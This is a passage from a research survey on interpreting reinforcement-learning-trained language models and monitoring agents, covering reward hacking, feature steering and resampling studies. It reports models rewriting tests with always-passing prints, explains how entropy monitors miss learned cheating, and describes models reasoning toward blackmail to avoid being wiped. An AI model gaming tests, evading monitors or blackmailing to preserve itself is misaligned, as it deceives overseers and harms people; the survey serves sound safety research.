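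Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, used the dominant update direction to study reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with and without a loophole in the prompt, and compared this direction at steps 20 and 80. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was about 0.8 in the run without the loophole and roughly 0.2 lower in the run where the model learned to cheat. In some layers of the cheating model, the similarity was below 0.1.

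A change like this in the update's direction shows that the model began to learn something different after step 20. Learning a new legitimate skill might also change the direction, so this measurement alone isn't enough to identify cheating.

Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent the model from learning to exploit the loophole. They found the main update directions in a short period of training on clean examples, then kept only the part of each later gradient that lay along them. Without this constraint, the model's true reward, measured with the loophole closed, peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. When updates were limited to five directions, it peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes. Some of that stability may come from limiting how much the model could learn. The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and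 one kind of loophole.

### Features and steering

Researchers can see what training changed by looking at the weights, but they study activations to learn what the change means. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a fixed pattern across many of the numbers. Researchers call such a direction a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label each feature by reading the text where it is active.

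To test whether a feature affects behaviour, they can steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations as it writes.

SAEs trained separately on two checkpoints number their features differently, so researchers can't follow a feature from one to the other. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by training a single SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all the later checkpoints. They then froze the dictionary and applied it to each checkpoint in turn. Their main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, with 13 checkpoints. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. A feature's drift is the change in its average activation:

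$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

About ten features changed gradually but substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13, 0.032 in layer 24, and 0.060 in layer 27, the second-to-last layer. The study elsewhere reports drifts of up to 0.81 for some of the same features, so these figures are useful only for comparing layers.

The strengthened features were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of steps. The weakened ones were active on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting text.

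### Steering towards the right format

Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the base model's activations at four strengths. They scored the answers for strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer inside the tag or box needed for the reward, and for lenient accuracy, which requires only the correct answer.

| Model | Strict accuracy (%) | Lenient accuracy (%) | Answers in required format (%) |
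|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Base, steered at strength 5 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Base, steered at strength 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Base, steered at strength 15 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Base, steered at strength 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

At strength 10, steering matched reinforcement learning on strict accuracy. Lenient accuracy changed much less in both cases, and the changes were within the margin of error. This short training run therefore mostly taught the model to format answers it could already find so that the grader could detect them. Only answers in the right format received a reward, so it isn't surprising that the model learned the format first. The confidence intervals imply about 120 test problems, so the gap between 19.2% and 17.5% is two problems.

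Longer training improved the model's reasoning somewhat. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, while the share of answers in the required format rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. If this test also had 120 problems, the model solved 13 more of them under lenient scoring, and part of that gain could be chance.

Steering reproduced the format more easily than the reasoning. When Du and colleagues removed a set of features linked to arithmetic from the trained model, its lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The arithmetic features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded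 in the base model. The model seems to need them at the right moments, so forcing them on constantly isn't enough.

The main limitation is that Du and colleagues trained the dictionary and measured drift on activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A feature that matters only halfway through a solution could be missing from the dictionary or show no drift. The dictionary also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained. The strengthened features looked similar in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but tests of their effect at those sizes were inconclusive.

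### Features that improve other tasks

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found features with a wider effect. They trained two base models on the same mathematics data by reinforcement learning and by SFT, then compared the models with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reads several models at once. SFT created many features that the base model lacked, while reinforcement learning created few.

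The next experiment used questions from five non-mathematical tests that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. Fifty features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B were more active in the RL model on all five tests. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them on in the base models led them to answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

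The choice of questions inflates both results. The base model's answer was always wrong, so on a question with four options, picking one of the other answers at random would be right a third of the time. Only the larger gains clearly exceed that. The features also affected results on two other tests, which Shi and colleagues had not used to find them, and this is better evidence that the features have a general role.

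### Steering at selected moments

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors inside a base model and recovered much of the gain from full training. Although the last layer's vector was added at every position, it acted mainly on the first token of the response, where it made words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. This fits the earlier finding that forcing a base model to begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain.

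Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, chose the moments explicitly:

1. They trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on sentences from a reasoning model's responses, which sorted the sentences by function, such as checking a result.
2. For each function, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the tokens the reasoning model would write.
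3. The base model then wrote new responses while the reasoning model read along.
4. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the function, and the matching vector steered the base model.

In four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gap in mathematics scores. In four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek R1, steering recovered 11%. The fairest comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter models that share a base model and reached almost the same scores. On MATH500, steering recovered 60% of the gap for the RL model and 15% for the imitation-trained model.

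In controls on two of the RL models, the method worked less well when the function, vectors or positions were random. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, and choosing the function at random lowered this to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors made the base model worse. Steering at random positions also made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse, but it recovered 28% of the gap in the 32-billion-parameter model.

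Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has. This fits the Fixed-SAE study, in which the arithmetic features worked only when the model kept them active itself. However, the reasoning model still determined when to steer, so these experiments, like cross-sampling, don't show that the change inside the network is simple.

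### Training that affects values

Two 2026 comparisons examine the internals of models whose training more directly concerns how they behave. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The models first wrote tests that their own code failed, then tried honest solutions, and from about step 25 replaced the tests with print statements that always passed.

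Wu and Tang found directions for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness" by subtracting the activations for paired sentences that differed only in that concept. They recomputed the directions after training, both with and without access to the tests, and all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means identical. But the model's responses activated the shortcut direction more strongly as cheating increased. The shortcut direction separated cheating from other responses with a score of 97, where chance is 50, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 51 to 57.

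This suggests that the models learned to cheat by using an existing concept more, as the mathematics models did with formatting and reasoning. But the sentences came from ordinary prose, where a small update might change little, so new features could have formed elsewhere. Rewriting a test is also a shortcut whatever the motive, so the direction may only reflect what the model was writing. Wu and Tang used the direction to suppress cheating, and found that lowering the reward of responses with high shortcut scores worked more reliably than removing the direction while the model wrote.

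Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by an AI model. They tested how easily a simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected responses using the activations at the last token. GRPO made this easier, PPO made little difference, and DPO made it harder in two of the three models. Different training methods can therefore teach the same preferences but change the activations differently. The classifier can show that the activations contain information about preferences, but not whether the model uses it. Because the test used only the last token's activations, it also can't show where in the response a preference took effect.

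### A procedure for locating a learned disposition

Researchers could combine these methods to find where in the network a disposition such as reward-seeking sits. They would first run the base and RL models on the same responses, some written by each model, in situations where the two behave differently. They would then rank the tokens by signed log-probability change to find those that training most encouraged or discouraged. A second model, trained on the same prompts with a reward unrelated to the disposition, would serve as a control.

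If the control changes at the same positions, the ranking reflects only general effects of training, such as a new opening word. The search also fails if no positions stand out, and the rest of the procedure then doesn't apply. In that case, the disposition may act through hundreds of small shifts, like the hint that biased a model's reasoning a little with each sentence.

Resampling then tests whether the candidate positions affect the outcome. At each position, the same model continues once from the token the base model prefers and once from the token the RL model prefers, and this is repeated to compare how often the behaviour follows each token. With 200 continuations per token and rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 5 points, so an effect at a single position must be about 10 points to be distinguishable from noise. Using separate sets of continuations to choose positions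 and to measure their effects avoids favouring positions whose effects looked large by chance. If the effects are no larger than those of swapping tokens at equally uncertain positions that training did not change, the candidates are probably just changes of wording.

The next comparison is internal. Each confirmed position needs matches that training did not change, with the same preceding token, similar entropy and a similar place in the response. Both models read identical text, and the researchers record the activations $h$ from which each model predicts the next token. The direction of interest is

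$$d = \operatorname{mean}_{C}\,(h_{\mathrm{RL}} - h_{\mathrm{base}}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{U}\,(h_{\mathrm{RL}} - h_{\mathrm{base}})$$

where $C$ is the set of confirmed positions and $U$ the set of unchanged matches. The subtraction removes whatever training changed everywhere, such as a general preference for short paragraphs.

An average over all tokens would hide much of this. Suppose a feature rises by 2 at 20 decisive positions in a 2,000-token response. Its average rises by only 0.02, so a layout feature that rises by 0.1 everywhere looks five times as important. If the decisive feature instead rises at ten of those positions and falls equally at the other ten, its average doesn't change. A measurement at the last token of the prompt would miss all 20 positions, because they come later, in the response.

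The comparison fails if $d$ doesn't separate confirmed positions from matched ones on new prompts. The decision may depend on many features or on a different layer. Alternatively, training may have made the same internal change everywhere but altered the choice only where it was already close, as in the example of adding 2 to a logit. In that case $d$ would be near zero, but the average change at the matched positions would be large, so researchers should report both.

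In the last test, researchers would add $d$ to the base model at the confirmed positions, remove it from the RL model at the same positions, and resample again. As controls, they would try random directions of equal size, and $d$ at the matched positions. The result fails if the controls work as well, if only the format changes, or if the behaviour appears only at strengths that damage the writing, as strength 20 did in the Fixed-SAE study. If removing $d$ stops the behaviour but adding it doesn't produce it, the behaviour depends on $d$ and something else, as with the arithmetic features. If $d$ works only on the kind of task that supplied the positions, it represents a habit specific to that task rather than a disposition.

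## Can decision points in agent transcripts be found and monitored?

Researchers can find where success became unlikely in some failed runs by restarting the agent from many points, but no signal that takes less compute does this reliably. Text monitors catch visible misbehaviour but often miss the decisive step. Entropy can fall to almost zero as a disposition grows stronger, though comparing the model with its base model still shows the change.

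### What a transcript contains

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's transcript as a sequence of steps. In each step, the model writes its reasoning and an action, and the surrounding software adds the result.

An agent's action can change files or send an email, so returning to an earlier step means restoring the environment as well as the text. For a mathematics solution, restoring the text is enough. The table compares five ways to look for decision points.

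| Evidence | What it requires | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The transcript | Loops, failed tool calls, stated plans | A decisive step may look ordinary |
| Token probabilities | The model's next-token distributions | Where the model was unsure what to write | Misses choices the model has settled |
| Base-model comparison | Both models' probabilities on the same text | Choices that training encouraged or discouraged | Doesn't show whether a choice affects the outcome |
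| Activations | The model's internals and labelled examples | A likely action before the text states it | May reflect the situation instead of a decision |
| Resampling | The model and a restorable environment | How far a step shifts the outcome | Cost |

### What a reader of the text can find

Wink is a text monitor that Meta runs on its coding agents. Every few steps, a second language model reads the transcript so far and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and repeated tool failures. If it finds one, the system adds a correction to the agent's input. Classifiers found such misbehaviour in 29% of a sample of about 43,000 sessions from before the corrections began.

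A judge model classified 91% of 5,194 runs with a single correction as recovered, meaning that the misbehaviour stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps. The agent did not have to finish the task to count as recovered, and some agents might have recovered without help. A 15-day trial that switched the system on for half of the traffic provides better evidence. In that trial, the system reduced tool failures, token use and interventions by engineers.

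A loop is easy to recognise in text, but the start of a wrong idea may not be. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, label each passage of a transcript with the kind of action it describes. In one software repair, they mark three turning points: the agent confirms the bug at turn 4, changes its approach at turn 6 and finds the cause at turn 9. These points are based on what the transcript describes, and showing that the outcome shifted there would require restarting the agent before and after each one.

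### Where failed runs are lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for software repair. Their agent, Qwen3.6-27B, made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks, with up to 100 steps per attempt. They studied 47 failed attempts at tasks the agent solved two to six times out of eight, because no step can lower the chance of success on a task the agent always fails.

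For each run, they rebuilt the files as they stood after a given step, let the agent continue with its remaining steps, and ran the task's tests on the result. They first ran eight continuations from every fifth or tenth step, then located the largest falls in the success rate more precisely, using up to 32 continuations on each side of a fall. The average run needed 331 continuations in total.

In 17 runs, a single fall in the chance of success accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance declined over several steps. The largest fall typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The agent was usually only reading something when it happened. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker agent, also tended to lose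 its chance of success early, and two thirds of its 60 failures were gradual.

Four OpenAI models then read the first agent's transcripts and marked the earliest mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the success rate fell most. Shen and colleagues measured the success rate before and after 95 of the marked steps and found no fall at 64. Two of the models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator was not clearly better at finding the fall, since the success rate did not fall at five of the ten human-marked steps that the researchers tested.

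The measured answer is uncertain. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with its result. With 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, the difference can have a standard error of 18 percentage points, which could hide a modest fall. Still, only 4 of the 95 steps showed a fall of 20 points or more.

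The restart results depend less on identifying one exact step. Shen and colleagues estimated the effect of abandoning a failing run and restarting the task with the remaining steps. Restarting as soon as a fresh start was clearly better than continuing would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever a judge marked a mistake would lower success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges also marked mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. Of 240 real restarts at the measured points, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

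Readers of transcripts are better at repairing a failed run than at naming its first mistake. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, where overlooking one policy memo can lead to the wrong refund. A model reads a failed run and picks one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there. The score is the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate after repeating its original action. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51 points.

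A useful repair can come later than the step where the run went wrong. If the agent missed a memo at step 10, opening it at step 30 may still save the task, provided the agent hasn't yet sent the refund. This, along with the simpler environment, may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but was the weakest live supervisor, and its two scores on the same runs differed by 14.5 points. Live supervision is harder partly because the supervisor can't use the eventual failure as a clue. A model's ability to diagnose past failures is therefore weak evidence that it can prevent new ones.

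### Uncertainty after tool results

Measuring token probabilities takes much less compute than running restarts. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of these probabilities in one agent that searched the web and another that ran Python. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, often above its level at the start of the task. Search results raised it more than Python output did, probably because a page of text leaves more to interpret than a number.

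After each tool result, their training method, ARPO, compares the entropy of the next few tokens with the entropy at the start of the run. If the entropy has risen enough, the model writes several continuations from that point, and each branch gets its own advantage. ARPO outperformed methods that sample only whole runs on 13 benchmarks, with about half as many tool calls in training. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly restricts its exploration bonus to the most uncertain tokens that follow a tool result.

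These gains suggest that the text after a tool result is a good place to explore during training. They don't show that the outcome is usually decided there, because the model may be unsure only about how to summarise what it has read. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) finds that good tool calls tend to lower entropy. Both findings can hold if entropy jumps when a result arrives and then falls below its earlier level once the model has used the information. In that case, a monitor that flags the jump would flag useful results as well as confusing ones.

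### Why an entropy alarm can miss a learned disposition

The more serious weakness concerns choices that training has settled. Suppose an agent whose code fails a test can either repair the code or edit the test so that it passes. The base model is equally likely to do either, and the choice comes down to one token. Reinforcement learning then rewards editing the test. The table shows the entropy at that token, whether it exceeds the 0.672-nat threshold for Wang and colleagues' top fifth of tokens by entropy, and the JS divergence from the base model.

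| Chance of editing the test (%) | Entropy (nats) | Flagged by entropy | Divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.693 | yes | 0 |
| 60 | 0.673 | yes | 0.005 |
| 80 | 0.500 | no | 0.05 |
| 98 | 0.098 | no | 0.18 |

The alarm stops firing just past a 60:40 split, and by the last row the agent cheats almost every time without triggering it. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 nats would flag the last row, but also a large share of ordinary text. The divergence rises instead, ending well above the 0.1 nats at which *Sparse but Critical* counts a position as changed. The signed log-probability change also shows whether each action became more or less likely, with +0.67 for editing the test and −3.2 for repairing the code.

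Comparing a trained model with its base model flags every change from training, including new habits of wording. If 2% of positions in a 100,000-token transcript exceed the threshold, someone has to sort through 2,000 positions. The comparison also can't reveal a disposition that the base model already had at full strength.

### What the comparison with a base model measures

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use the signed log-probability change to score agents' actions. Their argument assumes training with GRPO's KL penalty towards a reference model, weighted by $\beta$. If training reaches the best possible policy $\pi^*$, then for every text so far $s$ and next token $a$,

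$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $A^*$ is how much more return the token leads to than the model can expect from $s$ overall, counting the penalty as a cost. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

In theory, running both models over a transcript gives the credit for every token without resampling. This holds even when tool results are random, because $A^*$ averages over the possible results.

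Oh and colleagues used these scores to predict which customer-service conversations would succeed. Across four agents, the predictions scored 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Measures based on the agent's confidence alone did worse for every agent on both kinds of task. On retail tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted success considerably better than the token scores did for three of the four agents, just by reading the transcripts. The airline test has only 50 conversations per agent, and the researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, so the advantage over confidence may be overstated.

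They also guessed that the lowest-scoring step was the decisive error. On one of two sets of failures, this did nearly as well as a method trained for the purpose. But that benchmark's correct answers are human labels, and the restart experiments give reason to doubt that such labels mark the step that caused a run to fail.

The identity requires the reference model to be the one that training started from. In a test on the puzzle game Sokoban, comparing the trained model with that starting point picked a successful attempt for all 64 puzzles. Using an earlier base model instead improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. Outside researchers often have only the earlier model, because companies rarely release the intermediate ones.

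Even a perfectly accurate score would only measure progress towards the reward used in training. In the example of the failing test, editing the test gets a positive score because training rewarded it. Reviewers can look for mistakes among the lowest scores, but they have to check high scores too if they want to find learned cheating.

### Do activations show a decision before the text does?

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something about a model from its activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool. Just before the models wrote their first word of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.90 on the same scale for both models on two benchmarks. Their accuracy dipped when the reasoning was about 5% complete and was almost perfect by the end. The early prediction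 matched the final one in more than 80% of cases.

The probe may be detecting which action the prompt calls for instead of a decision by the model. If a user asks for the weather and the prompt includes a weather tool, the right action is fairly clear before any reasoning. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also finds that a model's upcoming tool calls can be predicted from most layers and positions, but that result could have the same explanation.

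Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models along the direction that separated tool calls from other responses. At the strongest setting, this changed the reasoning models' actions in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was toward or away from a tool call. Steering along an unrelated direction changed no actions. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally declined, but when steered, it produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

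This shows that the direction influences the action and that the written reasoning can adapt to justify it. It doesn't show that the model was committed to the action before it began reasoning, because the researchers kept steering while it reasoned.

The timing also depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to find a model's answer partway through its reasoning: using a probe, making the model answer at once, and having a second model read the text. On MMLU, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answer gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the second model could find it in the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved almost together. For GPT-OSS-120B, the probe and the forced answer were still ahead on GPQA-Diamond, but by less than on MMLU.

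Much of the early lead on MMLU may mean that the model could answer without reasoning. The reader could also report that the text had not yet indicated an answer, so its answers reflected what the model had written rather than what a good guesser could infer.

Mendi and Bent (2026) found in *Why2Speak* that the decision can appear later. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interrupt a conversation or stay silent. When it reasoned first, probes could recover the decision only as the reasoning went on. Probes could recover the decision at the end of the prompt in a version fine-tuned to decide without reasoning.

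They also describe two ways probes can mislead. Only about 13% of the examples called for an interruption, so a probe that always predicts silence is about 87% accurate. A probe at the end of the reasoning may only be detecting a conclusion the model has already written.

An early probe cannot reveal an agent's choice if that choice depends on a later tool result, so a monitor has to check again at each step. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes this approach and trains two probes on sparse-autoencoder features from just before each action. One predicts whether the agent needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the coming call is low, medium or high risk.

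### Which sentences lead to blackmail?

Resampling tests an effect that the other methods only suggest. In the same study where they found that hidden hints gradually biased reasoning, Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a fictional scenario in which an AI system called Alex manages a company's email. Alex learns that the chief technology officer will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair.

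The researchers collected 20 responses ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They generated 100 continuations from every sentence of the reasoning, and a judge model sorted these into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Another model labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

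Removing a sentence once is a weak test, because the model may write the same idea a few lines later. The first measurements, which ignored this, gave all kinds of sentence about the same importance. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of times they had to remove an idea before it stopped coming back:

1. They cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue.
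2. They searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it was similar enough, they cut the text there and resampled again.
4. They counted the rounds until no close match appeared.

They then estimated a sentence's importance from continuations in which its idea never returned:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{idea absent throughout})\;\|\;p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{sentence present})\,\big]$$

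Self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. 100 continuations are too few to detect an effect this small for a single sentence, so the result applies to these sentences as a group.

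The result is harder to dismiss because the labelling rules counted any plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation, which should have made that category look more important. But removing the sentence leaves the threat of the wipe in the prompt, and a motive could remain in the model's activations without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues therefore describe this as a null finding, not as proof that the models have no drive to preserve themselves.

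Plan-making sentences mattered more, such as a proposal to email the officer and make clear that his affair would come out. Part of this effect is nearly automatic, because the calculation keeps only continuations in which no similar plan ever appears, and a model that never plans to blackmail someone will rarely do it. Whatever kept the plan from returning may also have changed the outcome, so comparing those continuations with the rest doesn't fully isolate the plan's effect.

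A sentence with little causal effect can still be useful to a monitor. If models write about their own survival mainly in runs that end in blackmail, such a sentence is a warning sign even though deleting it would change little. Plans are a better target for an intervention than sentences like these.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains why researchers should resample a step rather than just delete it. Deletion leaves a transcript that the agent would not have produced, so the agent's next action may be a reaction to the gap. The paper also distinguishes a step's direct effect on the final decision from its total effect, which includes its influence through later steps. For example, finding a compromising email may not directly make an agent send a threat, but it can lead the agent to form a plan that results in one.

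### Why handwritten edits have less effect

Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For comparison, they had the model write several candidate sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

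Inserting sentences from outside the run had little effect on the outcome. The model's own resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The researchers repeated the test on a whistleblowing scenario and looked at the text just after each insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Ignored, blackmail (%) | Plan changed, blackmail (%) | Ignored, whistleblowing (%) | Plan changed, whistleblowing (%) |
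|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Same model, same point | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

The model receives only the words, so two identical sentences at the same point would have the same effect whoever wrote them. But an inserted sentence may fit the text less well than one the model wrote. A generic "But I'm not sure" in the middle of a detailed plan contains little the model can use, and the model often returns to what it was doing. A doubt that the model wrote itself is more likely to concern the plan.

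Selection could add to the difference between resampled and handwritten edits. A model that readily writes a doubt at some point may already be close to changing course there, so resampling would work best where change is easiest. Either way, a small response to a handwritten edit doesn't show that a model's reasoning has no effect on its actions. At least for blackmail, the kinds of insertion also differed less in their immediate effects than in their outcomes, since each kind changed the next part of the plan about two thirds of the time.

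### What would it cost to check a long run?

Suppose a transcript has 200 steps, and a developer generates 100 continuations of 2,000 tokens from each:

$$200 \times 100 \times 2{,}000 = 40 \text{ million tokens}$$

Checking every fourth step with 20 continuations reduces this to

$$50 \times 20 \times 2{,}000 = 2 \text{ million tokens}$$

Taking fewer samples raises the standard error of a 50% rate from 5 percentage points to 11. The wider spacing can also miss a sharp change like those Bigelow and colleagues found in single responses, or a fall that reverses within four steps.

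The example also assumes that 2,000 tokens are enough to see the outcome. That may be enough to see whether an agent sends a threatening email, but not whether it eventually fixes a bug. If each continuation took 50,000 tokens, even the reduced plan would use 50 million. The developer would also have to restore the agent's files for each continuation. Shen and colleagues could exactly replay only about three quarters of the runs they tried, because some programs print different values each time they run.

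An adaptive search takes less compute when there is a single sharp fall. It tests the midpoint, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the fall, locating one step among 200 in about eight tests. With 100 continuations per test and 2,000 tokens per continuation, the search uses about 1.6 million tokens, which is fewer than the every-fourth-step plan uses, and its errors are smaller. The method fails when the loss is gradual, as it was in most of the failed software repairs.

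A signal that takes little compute could in principle be used to choose where the search begins. Shen and colleagues simulated this with one judge's labels, and the search needed 255 continuations instead of 276, but accuracy did not improve.
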